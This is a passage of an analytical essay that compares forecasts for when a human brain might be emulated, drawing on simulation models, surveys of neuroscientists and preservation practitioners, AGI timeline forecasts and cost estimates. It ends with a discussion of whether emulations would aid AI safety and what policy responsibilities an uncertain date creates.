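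Hanson found this very hard to believe. He could accept that progress in computing will slow, but not that it will stop for good while artificial computing still costs far more than biological brains. He doubted that biological brains are anywhere near the best that physics allows. He added that if the money available for a project never grows, presumably the economy never grows either.

Economic growth would eventually allow many of the failed runs to succeed, though very slowly. At 3 percent a year, an economy takes about 78 years to grow tenfold. If the project's budget grew at the same rate, a project whose computer cost a thousand times its budget in 2100 could afford it in about 2334. This supports Hanson's complaint about "never", but it doesn't make an emulation more likely this century.

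In Appendix B, Sandberg tested the other half of the objection by replacing the S-shaped curve with a steady exponential, which has no floor. Every run then eventually gets enough computing power, but the median date moves from 2064 to 2115.

Removing the limit on progress makes the forecast date half a century later because computing improved faster after about 2000 than before. An S-shaped curve can follow that acceleration for a while before it flattens, but a steady exponential has to fit the whole record with a single, slower rate. If prices kept falling at the recent pace and never levelled off, computing would be ready earlier than in either version, and the date would depend on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg warns that a forecaster can get nearly any rate of progress by choosing where the fast period begins.

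He also writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". For the arrival date this is hard to accept, since a different curve moved the median by 51 years. Hanson was right to object to the floor, but his objection raises the chance that emulation happens eventually and gives no reason to expect it sooner. (His own guess in 2017, about a century, falls very close to the date in Appendix B.)

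### What 312 neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. The first was researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The second was people listed in the abstracts of recent meetings of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. They received 33 replies from the first group (a 12 percent response rate) and 279 from the second (7 percent). They paid $75 or $20 for a completed survey, and 230 people answered every required question.

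Such low response rates would normally be a serious problem. They are less of a concern here because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong feelings about brain emulation had no special reason to reply.

The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital version that copies a brain's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. Participants then gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The median answers were:

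| | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they appear. Participants chose from a fixed list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 would have had to choose 2125, so the median of 2125 could represent any date from about 2110 to 2137.

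Drawing a straight line between the 10 percent and 50 percent dates in these answers gives a chance of about 14 percent by 2080 and 30 percent by 2100. The line is only a convenience, and the medians don't describe any single person's beliefs, but a median of 2125 still leaves a considerable chance of success before then.

The neuroscientists put sixty years between the mouse and the human. The 2008 roadmap put only 11 to 19 years between emulations of the two, but it based that gap on the cost of computing. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and the cost of mapping a neuron has been halving roughly every five years. At that pace, it would take about 51 years for a human map to cost what a mouse map costs now. The neuroscientists may not have reasoned this way, but their gap is roughly what one would expect if mapping is the bottleneck.

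### What the 40 percent hides

The same survey is the source of the claim that neuroscientists put the chance of emulating a preserved brain at about 40 percent. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked participants to imagine a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it for storage. They then put three questions:

| Question | Median answer |
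|---|---|
| Would the brain retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory emulate it, memories included, using recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
| Could someone do so with recordings from the same animal while it was alive? | 62% |

Answers to the first question formed two clusters, one near 10 percent and the other near 75. Many neuroscientists think preserved structure is almost certainly not enough, and many others think it probably is, so relatively few hold a view near the median of 41 percent.

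The engram researchers' median estimate was 30 percent, against 50 for the others, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be chance. How much people said they knew about memory, preservation or modelling wasn't clearly related to their answers to the decoding question. Older participants were slightly more sceptical. The strongest correlation in the survey was between people's own estimates and what they thought other participants would say, so both camps seem to believe that most of their colleagues agree with them.

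Participants also disagreed about a more basic question, whether a memory can be read from the brain's structure alone. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but only 46 percent agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static map of the brain that included every molecule. Nearly half thought this would also require measurements of changing activity.

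### From a conditional date to a plain probability

Sandberg's 2064 is a conditional forecast. To turn it into an ordinary one, multiply it by the chance that its conditions hold:

P(emulation by a given year) = P(brains can be emulated) × P(computing gets cheap enough) × P(arrival by that year, if both are true).

Version 1.2 gives 80 percent for the second term and 50 percent by 2064 for the third. Sandberg doesn't estimate the first. He assumes that the problem of interpreting a scan has a solution, and says that the chance of this is impossible to estimate. Readers have to supply their own number, and the survey's 40 and 62 percent are reasonable ones to try. The table adds 90 percent for an optimist:

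| Chance that brains can be emulated | By 2053 | By 2064 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| 62% | 12% | 25% | 37% |
| 90% | 18% | 36% | 54% |

For example, the middle entry is 0.62 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 25 percent. In the first two rows, the chance of ever succeeding is below 50 percent, so someone with those beliefs has no median arrival date, even if they accept everything else in a model whose headline date is 2064.

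The 40 percent is probably too low for this purpose, because the question was about reproducing the memories of one particular brain, which a generic human emulation wouldn't have to do. Multiplying the terms also treats them as independent, which they aren't quite. If brains depend on fine molecular detail, scans will probably miss it and it will be hard to simulate, so the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. In the most extreme case, every run that fails on computing would have failed anyway, and the 16 percent would rise to 20.

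The neuroscientists' dates don't need this adjustment. Their options included "never," so their answers should already reflect any doubts about feasibility, and applying the 40 percent figure to their 2125 date would count those doubts twice. In the same form, the two forecasts are closer than the 61-year gap between their dates suggests. For someone who accepts the 40 percent figure, Sandberg's model gives a 24 percent chance by 2080, while the neuroscientists' answers imply about 14 percent.

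### Forecasts without a calculation

Other forecasts of human emulation are closer to informed opinion. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Eth, Foust and Whale considered whether it was plausible by 2063. They said it would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. They thought the two biggest uncertainties were whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. Combining these gave them four scenarios, and they thought the most likely was that emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

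The year 2063 was fifty years from when they were writing, so it marks the end of the period they studied and is not an estimate of when emulation will arrive. Their first uncertainty has turned out badly so far, because nobody has such probes. The plan for the human brain in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is designed to work without complete recordings.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, one of whose researchers co-wrote that report, said human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and might happen within the lifetime of people now living. Schons uses much the same phrase, and neither gives a probability. If "a few decades" means three to five, emulation would arrive between 2056 and 2076, near Sandberg's middle range and roughly fifty to seventy years before the neuroscientists' median.

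The Allen Institute reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly, or roughly 2029 to 2034. The surveyed neuroscientists expected even the worm to take until about 2045. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as an emulation. A fly model could meet the minimal standard while behaving quite unlike a fly, but the survey required behaviour indistinguishable from the real animal's. Neuroscientists may also be wary after forty years of trouble with the worm.

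In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), six researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discuss whole brain emulation, but none says when a human brain will be emulated. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says scientists have not agreed on what a good enough model would be. Ila Fiete, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences, thinks transferring consciousness could be possible, but points out that nobody knows exactly what most of the brain's circuits do. Alan Jasanoff, who has written a book on how brain and body together make people who they are, finds it hard to imagine how anyone could transfer consciousness, but adds "never say never".

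The article's one relevant figure is an estimate that mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, until about 2036 to 2041. The neuroscientists' median estimate for a mouse emulation is 2065, which would leave about 24 to 29 years to turn the map into a working emulation.

Another doctoral student, Davy Deng, noticed that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. He thinks both hype and scepticism have obscured real progress. He wants to start with the worm's wiring diagram and add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal.

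### People who preserve brains

Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people, usually just after legal death, in the hope of one day reviving them. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues invited 46 people who work in the field and collected answers from 22. They found the invitees through their own contacts and among the speakers at a biostasis conference.

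The respondents thought whole brain emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first for people preserved with today's techniques. They ranked it only slightly ahead of repairing the tissue with molecular machines, which is even further from existing technology. They disagreed about whether an emulation would be the revived person or just a copy.

This ranking is little help in predicting when emulation will arrive, because even the first of several possibilities can be very distant. The practitioners were also not uniformly hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues asked them when a major regulator would approve a preservation procedure for medical use based on indirect evidence, such as intact wiring. The most common dated answer was 2060 to 2100. Eight of the 22 said they didn't know, and two said never.

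### Why 50 percent by 2050 is a different forecast

One recent survey appears to put the date much earlier. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to count only those whose capacity for wellbeing is at least roughly human. The median chance that such a system would exist was:

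| By 2025 | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 73% |

The 2050 figure is for any digital mind, which could be a conscious chatbot as well as a conscious brain emulation, so it is not a forecast for brain emulation alone. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital mind to be an AI system based on machine learning. Some explained that they expected human-level AI soon and brain emulation much later. Participants also gave a 20 percent chance of a digital mind by 2030, which they would hardly have done if they had brain emulation in mind.

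The 50 percent figure sets at most an upper limit on the probability of a human emulation by 2050. If a participant is certain that any human emulation would have experiences, the probability they give for one by 2050 can't be higher than the probability they give for a digital mind of any kind by then, but it could be 49 percent or 1 percent. If they think an emulation might feel nothing, the limit doesn't apply, because an emulation could exist without counting as a digital mind.

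The survey's medians also varied by group. For 2040, the median was 50 percent among AI specialists, 35 percent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among professional forecasters. Only seven forecasters took part, too few to prove much, but making predictions is their job. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

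### Who was asked, and what they stand to gain

Each group answered a somewhat different question, and most of them have some interest in the answer:

| Source | Who made the forecast | What counts as success | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | One researcher, with a simulation | One human brain running in real time | Emulation is one of his main research subjects |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 312 neuroscientists | Behaviour that nobody can tell from the original's | Little for most participants, more for the survey's authors |
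| McKenzie and colleagues | 22 biostasis practitioners | Reviving a preserved person | Their work makes sense only if revival is possible |
| Allen Institute | A research organisation that maps and models brains | A model that behaves for the same reasons as a brain | Public interest and funding |
| Caviola and Saad | 67 specialists, mostly in digital minds, AI and philosophy | A computer with experiences | Earlier dates make their subject more urgent |

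The neuroscientists have the least to gain and give the latest dates, but this doesn't show that the others are being dishonest. People who think emulation is feasible are more likely to work on it, so those in the field would lean towards early dates even if money and careers had no effect on them. They may also know more about emulation. A typical COSYNE attendee studies how neural circuits compute, and may never have looked at what it costs to proofread a connectome or how quickly that cost is falling.

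The people who ran the survey of neuroscientists have a stake in brain preservation. A grant from CryoDAO, an association that funds cryopreservation research, paid for the survey. Kendziorra runs a company that sells biostasis, McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on why humanity should abolish death. McKenzie and Kendziorra also co-wrote the study of biostasis practitioners, so the two surveys aren't fully independent. The results don't help anyone selling preservation, though, since the typical neuroscientist thinks a preserved brain probably couldn't be emulated from its structure alone. The team also published the questions and all the responses, so others can check its analysis.

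The neuroscientists probably offer the best starting point for the period from 2040 to 2100. They are the largest group sampled, most have little at stake, and they could answer "never". But few of them are trained forecasters, and it would be reasonable to move somewhat towards the earlier dates if work on small animals' brains goes well.

The forecasts for small animals will also be the first that can be checked. If nobody has emulated a zebrafish or a fly by 2034, the forecast of a "few decades" for a human brain will look doubtful, because the plan for humans relies on rules that researchers expect to learn from small animals. If someone has, and the emulated animal behaves convincingly, the neuroscientists' forecast of 2045 for the much simpler worm will probably have been at least a decade too late, and their forecast for humans may be too late as well.

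## Would advanced AI bring the date forward?

AI will probably bring the date forward, but how far depends on how capable it becomes. Tools like today's mainly speed up computer work, but the slowest work happens in a laboratory. An AI that could take over the research might cut decades of work to a few years. It would also remove one of the main reasons to build an artificial brain, because people would already have a machine that could think for them.

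Most forecasts that give a date don't separate out the effect of advanced AI. Sandberg's model has no term for AI that does research, and the surveyed neuroscientists' dates don't show how much help from AI each person expected.

### Which steps AI can speed up

Tracing neurons is the easiest step to hand over to AI, and programs such as PATHFINDER already do much of it. A human brain would require automated proofreading, because at three and a half hours per neuron, people would need about 300 billion hours, or some 150 million years of full-time work. Schons's forecast already assumes automated proofreading, so moving his date forward because AI will help with tracing would count the same help twice.

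AI can also speed up model fitting and write faster simulation software. But Schons thinks the main shortage is data, and faster software can't make up for that.

Microscopes are harder to speed up. AI can operate them and catch mistakes, but each one can image only a limited amount of tissue a day, so finishing sooner mostly means buying more of them. The tissue also needs chemical treatment before imaging, which takes several weeks regardless of the number of microscopes.

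Experiments on living cells are the hardest part of the research to speed up. An hour of brain activity takes an hour to record, tracking how a synapse changes over several days takes several days, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature. The methods that show synapses most clearly also destroy the tissue, so each sample shows only a single moment. AI could still help a great deal by choosing more informative experiments, so researchers need fewer.

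### A tenfold gain that changes nothing

Suppose that tracing a mouse brain takes 10 years. Animal experiments take 12 years and run at the same time. Fitting and testing the model can start only when both are complete, and takes another 2 years. The total is

max(10, 12) + 2 = 14 years.

These durations are invented, but they show how little a large improvement can achieve:

| What AI speeds up | Tracing | Experiments | Fitting | Total |
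|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 years |
| Tracing, tenfold | 1 | 12 | 2 | 14 years |
| Tracing and fitting, tenfold | 1 | 12 | 0.2 | 12.2 years |
| Experiments, by a quarter | 10 | 9 | 2 | 12 years |
| Tracing tenfold, experiments by a quarter | 1 | 9 | 2 | 11 years |

Making tracing ten times faster saves a lot of labour but doesn't shorten the project, which still has to wait for the experiments. A modest improvement in the experiments saves two years, and faster tracing can save another year only once that improvement has been made.

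For much the same reason, Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across the whole project. It has dozens of interdependent steps, and many rely on skills that take years to learn at the laboratory bench. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, his optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one. He adds that the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

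### If AI did all the research

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, estimates how soon emulation could follow artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI would be a much more powerful kind of AI, able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The memo's author used Claude, an AI model, extensively for the calculations and the writing, and presents the numbers as rough.

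The memo divides the problem into scanning, which captures the state of one particular brain, and "functionalization", working out the rules by which neurons respond and change. The author thinks the rules for the first few seconds are probably within reach, partly because people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This is weak evidence, because their remaining neurons still follow the right rules, while a modeller's mistake could affect every neuron at once.

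The rules for learning over hours and days are the bigger worry. Antidepressants, sedatives and small genetic differences all alter mood or memory by changing the brain's chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem normal at first and then drift, as a person can on long-term medication. By the memo's estimate, a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Detailed computer simulations could replace some of the experiments, but at present each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

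Even with a superintelligent AI in charge, three stages would have to happen more or less in order:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Working out the rules | 3–12 months |
| Scanning and emulating a mouse, then checking its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about 6 months as a very optimistic total and says it could easily exceed 12, though its summary mentions several years.

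Scanning a human brain on this schedule would require large-scale industry. The author estimates that 16,000 microscopes could do it in a year, so doing it in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. At up to $250,000 each, the microscopes alone would cost as much as $12 to 24 billion. The estimate of 16,000 combines a method that has high enough resolution but is slow with microscopes that are 56 times faster but don't yet have high enough resolution.

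Checking the result may be an even greater obstacle. Testing whether an emulated mouse learns and remembers normally for a year requires a year of observations from live mice. Researchers could collect these in advance, but only if they knew what to measure. A year from AGI to emulation therefore looks more like a lower limit than a likely figure, though it would still be far quicker than any forecast that assumes humans do the research.

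### When general AI might arrive

Two forecasts from 2026 show how widely opinions differ:

| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers | A panel of experts |
| What has to exist | An "Automated Coder": AI so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour |
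| Date | Median of mid-2028 | 80 percent chance before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median estimate from late 2029 to an earlier date. A second update later that year again shortened the project's timelines slightly.

The slower forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also published in 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, the experts give a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these figures by the 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

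Part of the gap comes from definitions, since writing software is one occupation and the panel's AGI has to master all the mainly non-physical ones. Sarma and colleagues describe a single survey of AI researchers in which definitions made an even larger difference. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also found that forecasts from several methods had moved earlier in recent years.

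A machine could meet either of the 2026 definitions without being able to handle brain tissue. An Automated Coder would help with tracing and simulation, which are already the easiest steps to speed up. The panel's AGI could also plan experiments and design equipment, but people or robots would still have to do the laboratory work. The memo's one-year schedule depends on a machine more capable than either, so adding one year to 2028 or 2050 would give a date for emulation that is much too early.

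But the neuroscientists' estimate of 2125 looks too late if one accepts even the slower AI forecast. If there is a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, researchers could have its help for at least half of the century. Emulation could then arrive well before 2100, if brains can be emulated at all and somebody still wants to pay for it.

### Who would still want an artificial brain?

In both forecasts, general AI is likely to come before a human emulation, and the specialists in the digital minds survey expected the same order. If AI does come first, a company that wanted cheap intellectual work would have little reason to emulate a brain.

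Running an emulation would also be expensive. The memo's central estimate is that it would take 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, which together cost about $40,000 an hour. The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior office worker. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

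The true cost might be higher than the central figure. The memo puts the memory needed at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips of 80 gigabytes each. The central figure is lower because it assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe in a detailed brain model.

If falling chip prices halved the cost of computing every two years, an emulation would cost no more than the office worker in about 11 to 15 years. But ordinary AI would get cheaper too, so emulations still couldn't compete with it unless they became much more efficient. The author doubts that they ever will, because the brain evolved under constraints that engineers don't share.

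Science and medicine are better reasons to continue working on emulation. Schons began studying it to reduce the risks of AI, but is now less sure that it would. He puts more weight on using emulations to study how brains compute, how neurons give rise to personality and consciousness, and what might help in mental illness. Researchers could also try some experiments on an emulation before doing them on living subjects. General AI might find treatments by other means, which would weaken the medical case. The scientific case wouldn't weaken nearly as much, because understanding the human brain would still require an accurate model of one.

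General AI can't replace brain emulation for people who hope to survive as emulations, because they want their own memories and character to continue. AI might help them by making the research cheaper and society rich enough to fund it. But the emulation would have to be of their own brain, and they would have to accept that the copy was really them.

### Would emulations be safer than other AI?

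Some people want emulations because they worry about AI. A faithful copy of a decent person would start with human values, which engineers don't know how to guarantee in an artificial system. Many copies of trusted experts could work on AI safety, or engineers could gradually increase one copy's intelligence until it became a superintelligence that still cared about people. A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values.

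According to the memo, all three are unconvincing. The copies would probably arrive after AGI, too late to guide its development, and a small error in the rules could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Making an emulation much more intelligent would change it far more than any drug does. Language models already contain a lot of information about human values, and researchers can question living people instead.

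The point about errors is the most persuasive, because an unfaithful copy loses the property that was supposed to make it safe. Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy, since a person's good conduct in ordinary life is limited evidence of how they would behave as software with unusual power and no body.

The memo also estimates what it would be worth to spend $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives. The author thinks the money could matter only if governments agreed to halt further AI development for long enough to build emulations. It would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulations take T months to build, the chance that arriving Δ months sooner makes the difference is about

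h × Δ × e^(−hT).

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this is at most 0.9 percent, and the author uses 0.3 percent. The remaining guesses are a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety, a 10 percent chance of a halt in that case, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. Multiplying all four gives

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. The author concludes that the investment is probably not worthwhile. Changing each of the three 10 percent guesses to 30 percent would make the answer 27 times larger, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the case depends on than for its result.

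### The case that emulation research is harmful

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, another essay on LessWrong, accepts that a true human emulation could be very good for humanity. It objects that researchers would understand parts of the brain, such as how it learns, long before they could emulate the whole. AI developers could use that knowledge to build more powerful systems with none of a human's restraint. The essay also argues that research that produced nothing useful to AI developers would probably not be close to a real emulation either.

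The essay's author also objects to filling gaps in the data with machine learning, because it's easier to train a model to be capable than to be capable in a human way. Some of Lappalainen and colleagues' fly networks did their task well with cells that behaved unlike a real fly's. A human emulation trained this way might also work well without thinking like a person.

So far, AI has borrowed little from neuroscience. By the memo's estimate, $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The essay's author replies that neuroscience has had little to offer because it hasn't yet got far. Both can be right, because an average over past research is weak evidence about a project that was close to succeeding.

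Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, largely agreed in the comments about whole-emulation projects, but defended some kinds of brain mapping. He thinks the danger lies in learning how the cortex works things out for itself. Other parts of the brain produce innate drives such as compassion, through perhaps a few thousand groups of neurons. Understanding those might help engineers give an AI good motives without making it more capable. He estimates that biologists characterise only about ten groups a year, so the work would take centuries. A connectome could show them which groups to study first.

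The author answered that many people have promised to help safety a lot while speeding up AI only a little, often with bad results, and that funders have been bad at telling which projects would do this. Byrnes thought this was a reason to be suspicious of such projects, but not to reject them all without examining them. His distinction seems right for mapping, since a wiring diagram doesn't by itself reveal how a brain learns. It is a weaker defense of research on the rules of learning, which any lasting emulation would need.

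If general AI arrives decades before emulation, partial emulations will have little to add to it, and complete ones will come too late to replace it. Both the danger and the benefit of emulation research would be much greater during a long halt in AI development. Emulation researchers would have time to catch up, but their partial results could also give someone a way to build the systems that the halt was meant to prevent.

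## What responsibilities does a distant and uncertain date create now?

A human brain emulation could be forty years away, or a hundred, or impossible. That uncertainty is a poor basis for detailed laws, but several responsibilities don't depend on the date. Researchers and companies are already announcing results, funders are choosing between this work and other neuroscience, and patients are giving tissue and data. It is less clear how much anyone should do now about machines that don't exist yet.

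### Easy to steer, hard to understand

The standard argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain. Genus and Stirling quote his 1980 version in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control is "costly and slow". In 1908, for example, governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of controlling a technology later to the groups that form around it and have an interest in keeping it.

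Brain emulation is at an early stage, and so few people work on it directly that a government could change its direction by altering a few grants. But nobody knows what the government would be regulating. Emulations might be too expensive for most uses, or cheap enough to run by the billion from the start. Rules written for one case would probably be useless in the other.

Collingridge's answer was to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and make decisions people can later correct, rather than to forecast better. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but neglect most of these remedies.

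For brain emulation, his advice would favour funding several mapping methods at once and keeping at least some original images in case better software comes along. It also suggests asking people who donate brain tissue whether anyone may use it to build a running model. Donors can't answer after they die, so researchers can't wait to ask until emulation looks closer. Adding the question to a consent form would take very little effort, so little would be lost if the answer never mattered.

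### Rules that take twenty years

Suppose rules for human emulations would take twenty years to agree on and bring into force. If the first emulation arrives in 2065, work on the rules has to start by 2045, 19 years from 2026. If it arrives in 2125, work can wait until 2105, 79 years from 2026.

These dates are close to the medians in Sandberg's model and the survey of neuroscientists, and a median is a bad deadline. Someone who believes there is a 50 percent chance of an emulation by 2125, and starts 20 years of preparation in 2105, has a 50 percent chance of finishing too late. To cut that risk to 10 percent, they would have to finish by 2075, the neuroscientists' 10 percent date, and so start by 2055.

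Rules started in 2026 would be ready in 2046, and rules started in 2036 would be ready in 2056, so a ten-year delay matters only if an emulation arrives between 2046 and 2056. If we assume a 62 percent chance that brains can be emulated and otherwise accept Sandberg's model, linear interpolation between his dates gives about a 9 percent chance of that. Spreading the neuroscientists' 10 percent evenly over the fifty years before 2075 gives about 2 percent. The headline dates are sixty years apart, but the chance that starting now would matter differs only by a factor of four or five.

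Even a 2 percent chance would probably justify paying a few people to work out definitions and tests, which will be useful whatever rules are eventually adopted, but it wouldn't justify negotiating a treaty on how emulated people should vote.

Governments could also wait for a milestone instead of a date, but they would have to choose it carefully. Suppose they start work on the rules when someone first emulates a mouse:

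| Source of the estimate | Time from mouse to human | When the rules are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed neuroscientists | 60 years | 40 years early |
| 2008 roadmap, from the cost of computing | 11–19 years | 1–9 years late |
| 2026 memo, with superintelligent AI doing the research | 2–4 months | Nearly 20 years late |

A convincing artificial fly or zebrafish brain would be a safer signal to act on than a mouse brain. If AI could take over the research, no milestone in neuroscience would give enough warning, and any useful rules would have to cover the AI.

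### When "if" becomes "then"

The best-known objection to this planning comes from Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt. He was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), but his objection applies equally to artificial brains. He criticizes arguments that start with a mere possibility ("if we could extend life indefinitely"), then treat it as fact to make a demand on people now ("then anyone who opposes the research is complicit in murder").

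One of Nordmann's examples is a forecast about devices that let paralysed people spell words by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, a "similar rate of progress" might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Neither obvious reading of that phrase gives 2020. Adding the same number of bits each year gives about 22 letters, or perhaps four words, a minute by then. Multiplying by the same factor every four years reaches 150 words a minute by about 2013. Nordmann's deeper objection was that no trend led from spelling by concentration to transmitting thoughts.

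People can leave out the conditions when they repeat a brain emulation forecast. Sandberg's forecast, for example, gives a 50 percent chance by 2064 only if certain conditions hold. Eliasmith wrote in one essay that the technology "lies just around the corner" and also that his predictions were probably wrong. He still wanted researchers, governments and companies to discuss the technology's costs and benefits.

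Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so people who focus it on incredible futures neglect the present. He contrasts this with global warming, where the public became convinced that the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, give the example of deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes help people with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and even their personalities. They thought ethicists were mostly overlooking this while debating machines that read thoughts.

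### Replies to Nordmann

Nordmann and Rip cite the philosopher Rebecca Roache among those who want people to think about profound changes as early as possible. Roache considers the issue of speculation a red herring and argues that ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which need not be most current or most likely. An outcome with a 5 percent chance of happening, but a hundred times the harm of a certain one, would then deserve five times the attention. But this calculation depends on an estimate of relative harm, and when the stakes are as poorly understood as they are here, a guess at that number could justify almost any priority.

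Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree that ethicists have been too trusting but think that checking technical feasibility isn't enough. A promise about a new technology usually contains three claims: that it will work, that people will use it, and that it will do good. They recommend scepticism about the first two and more imagination about the third, because morality can change along with technology. One such promise is that an emulated brain will let researchers test psychiatric drugs without risking patients. This may greatly underestimate how hard the emulation would be to build. It may also overstate the benefit, because if the emulation could suffer, the tests might just move the risk from patients to the emulation.

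The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Nordmann doesn't object to far-fetched scenarios as thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He also says an extrapolation deserves scrutiny if people use it to justify research that someone is already funding. Brain emulation easily meets that test, since the promise of a simulated human brain helped win hundreds of millions of euros in funding.

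Nordmann's own judgement of what was incredible has aged badly in one case. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made "a big assumption". Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. His logic was sound, but the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute now in effect give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050. Anyone who had followed his advice on AI would have lost nearly twenty years of preparation.

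His comparison with global warming is still a good guide for brain emulation. The cost of mapping a neuron has been falling for forty years, so it is reasonable to plan for cheaper maps. There is no comparable record of progress in turning a map into a working mind, so plans that depend on that step should stay small and easy to revise.

### Who answers for today's machines?

Caviola and Saad summarise several critics who think that talk of future artificial minds already does harm. Joanna Bryson and her co-authors fear that moral consideration for AI systems would leave people worse off. Carissa Véliz warns that it could let the humans responsible for harmful algorithms escape accountability. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk want more tangible problems with AI to come first.

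Nordmann had noticed a version of this in 2007. One of his examples of "if and then" reasoning was the proposal that, if machines become more independent, criminal law should hold them responsible.

A credible date for artificial brains wouldn't change who is to blame for harm now. Suppose everyone knew that the first human emulation would arrive in 2065. A surgeon in 2026 uses a computer model of a patient's brain to decide which tissue to remove, and the model is wrong. The people who built the model, the hospital that bought it and the surgeon who relied on it could all be to blame. The model can't understand a duty, pay compensation or change its behavior out of regret, and neither knowing about 2065 nor calling it a "digital twin" gives it these abilities.

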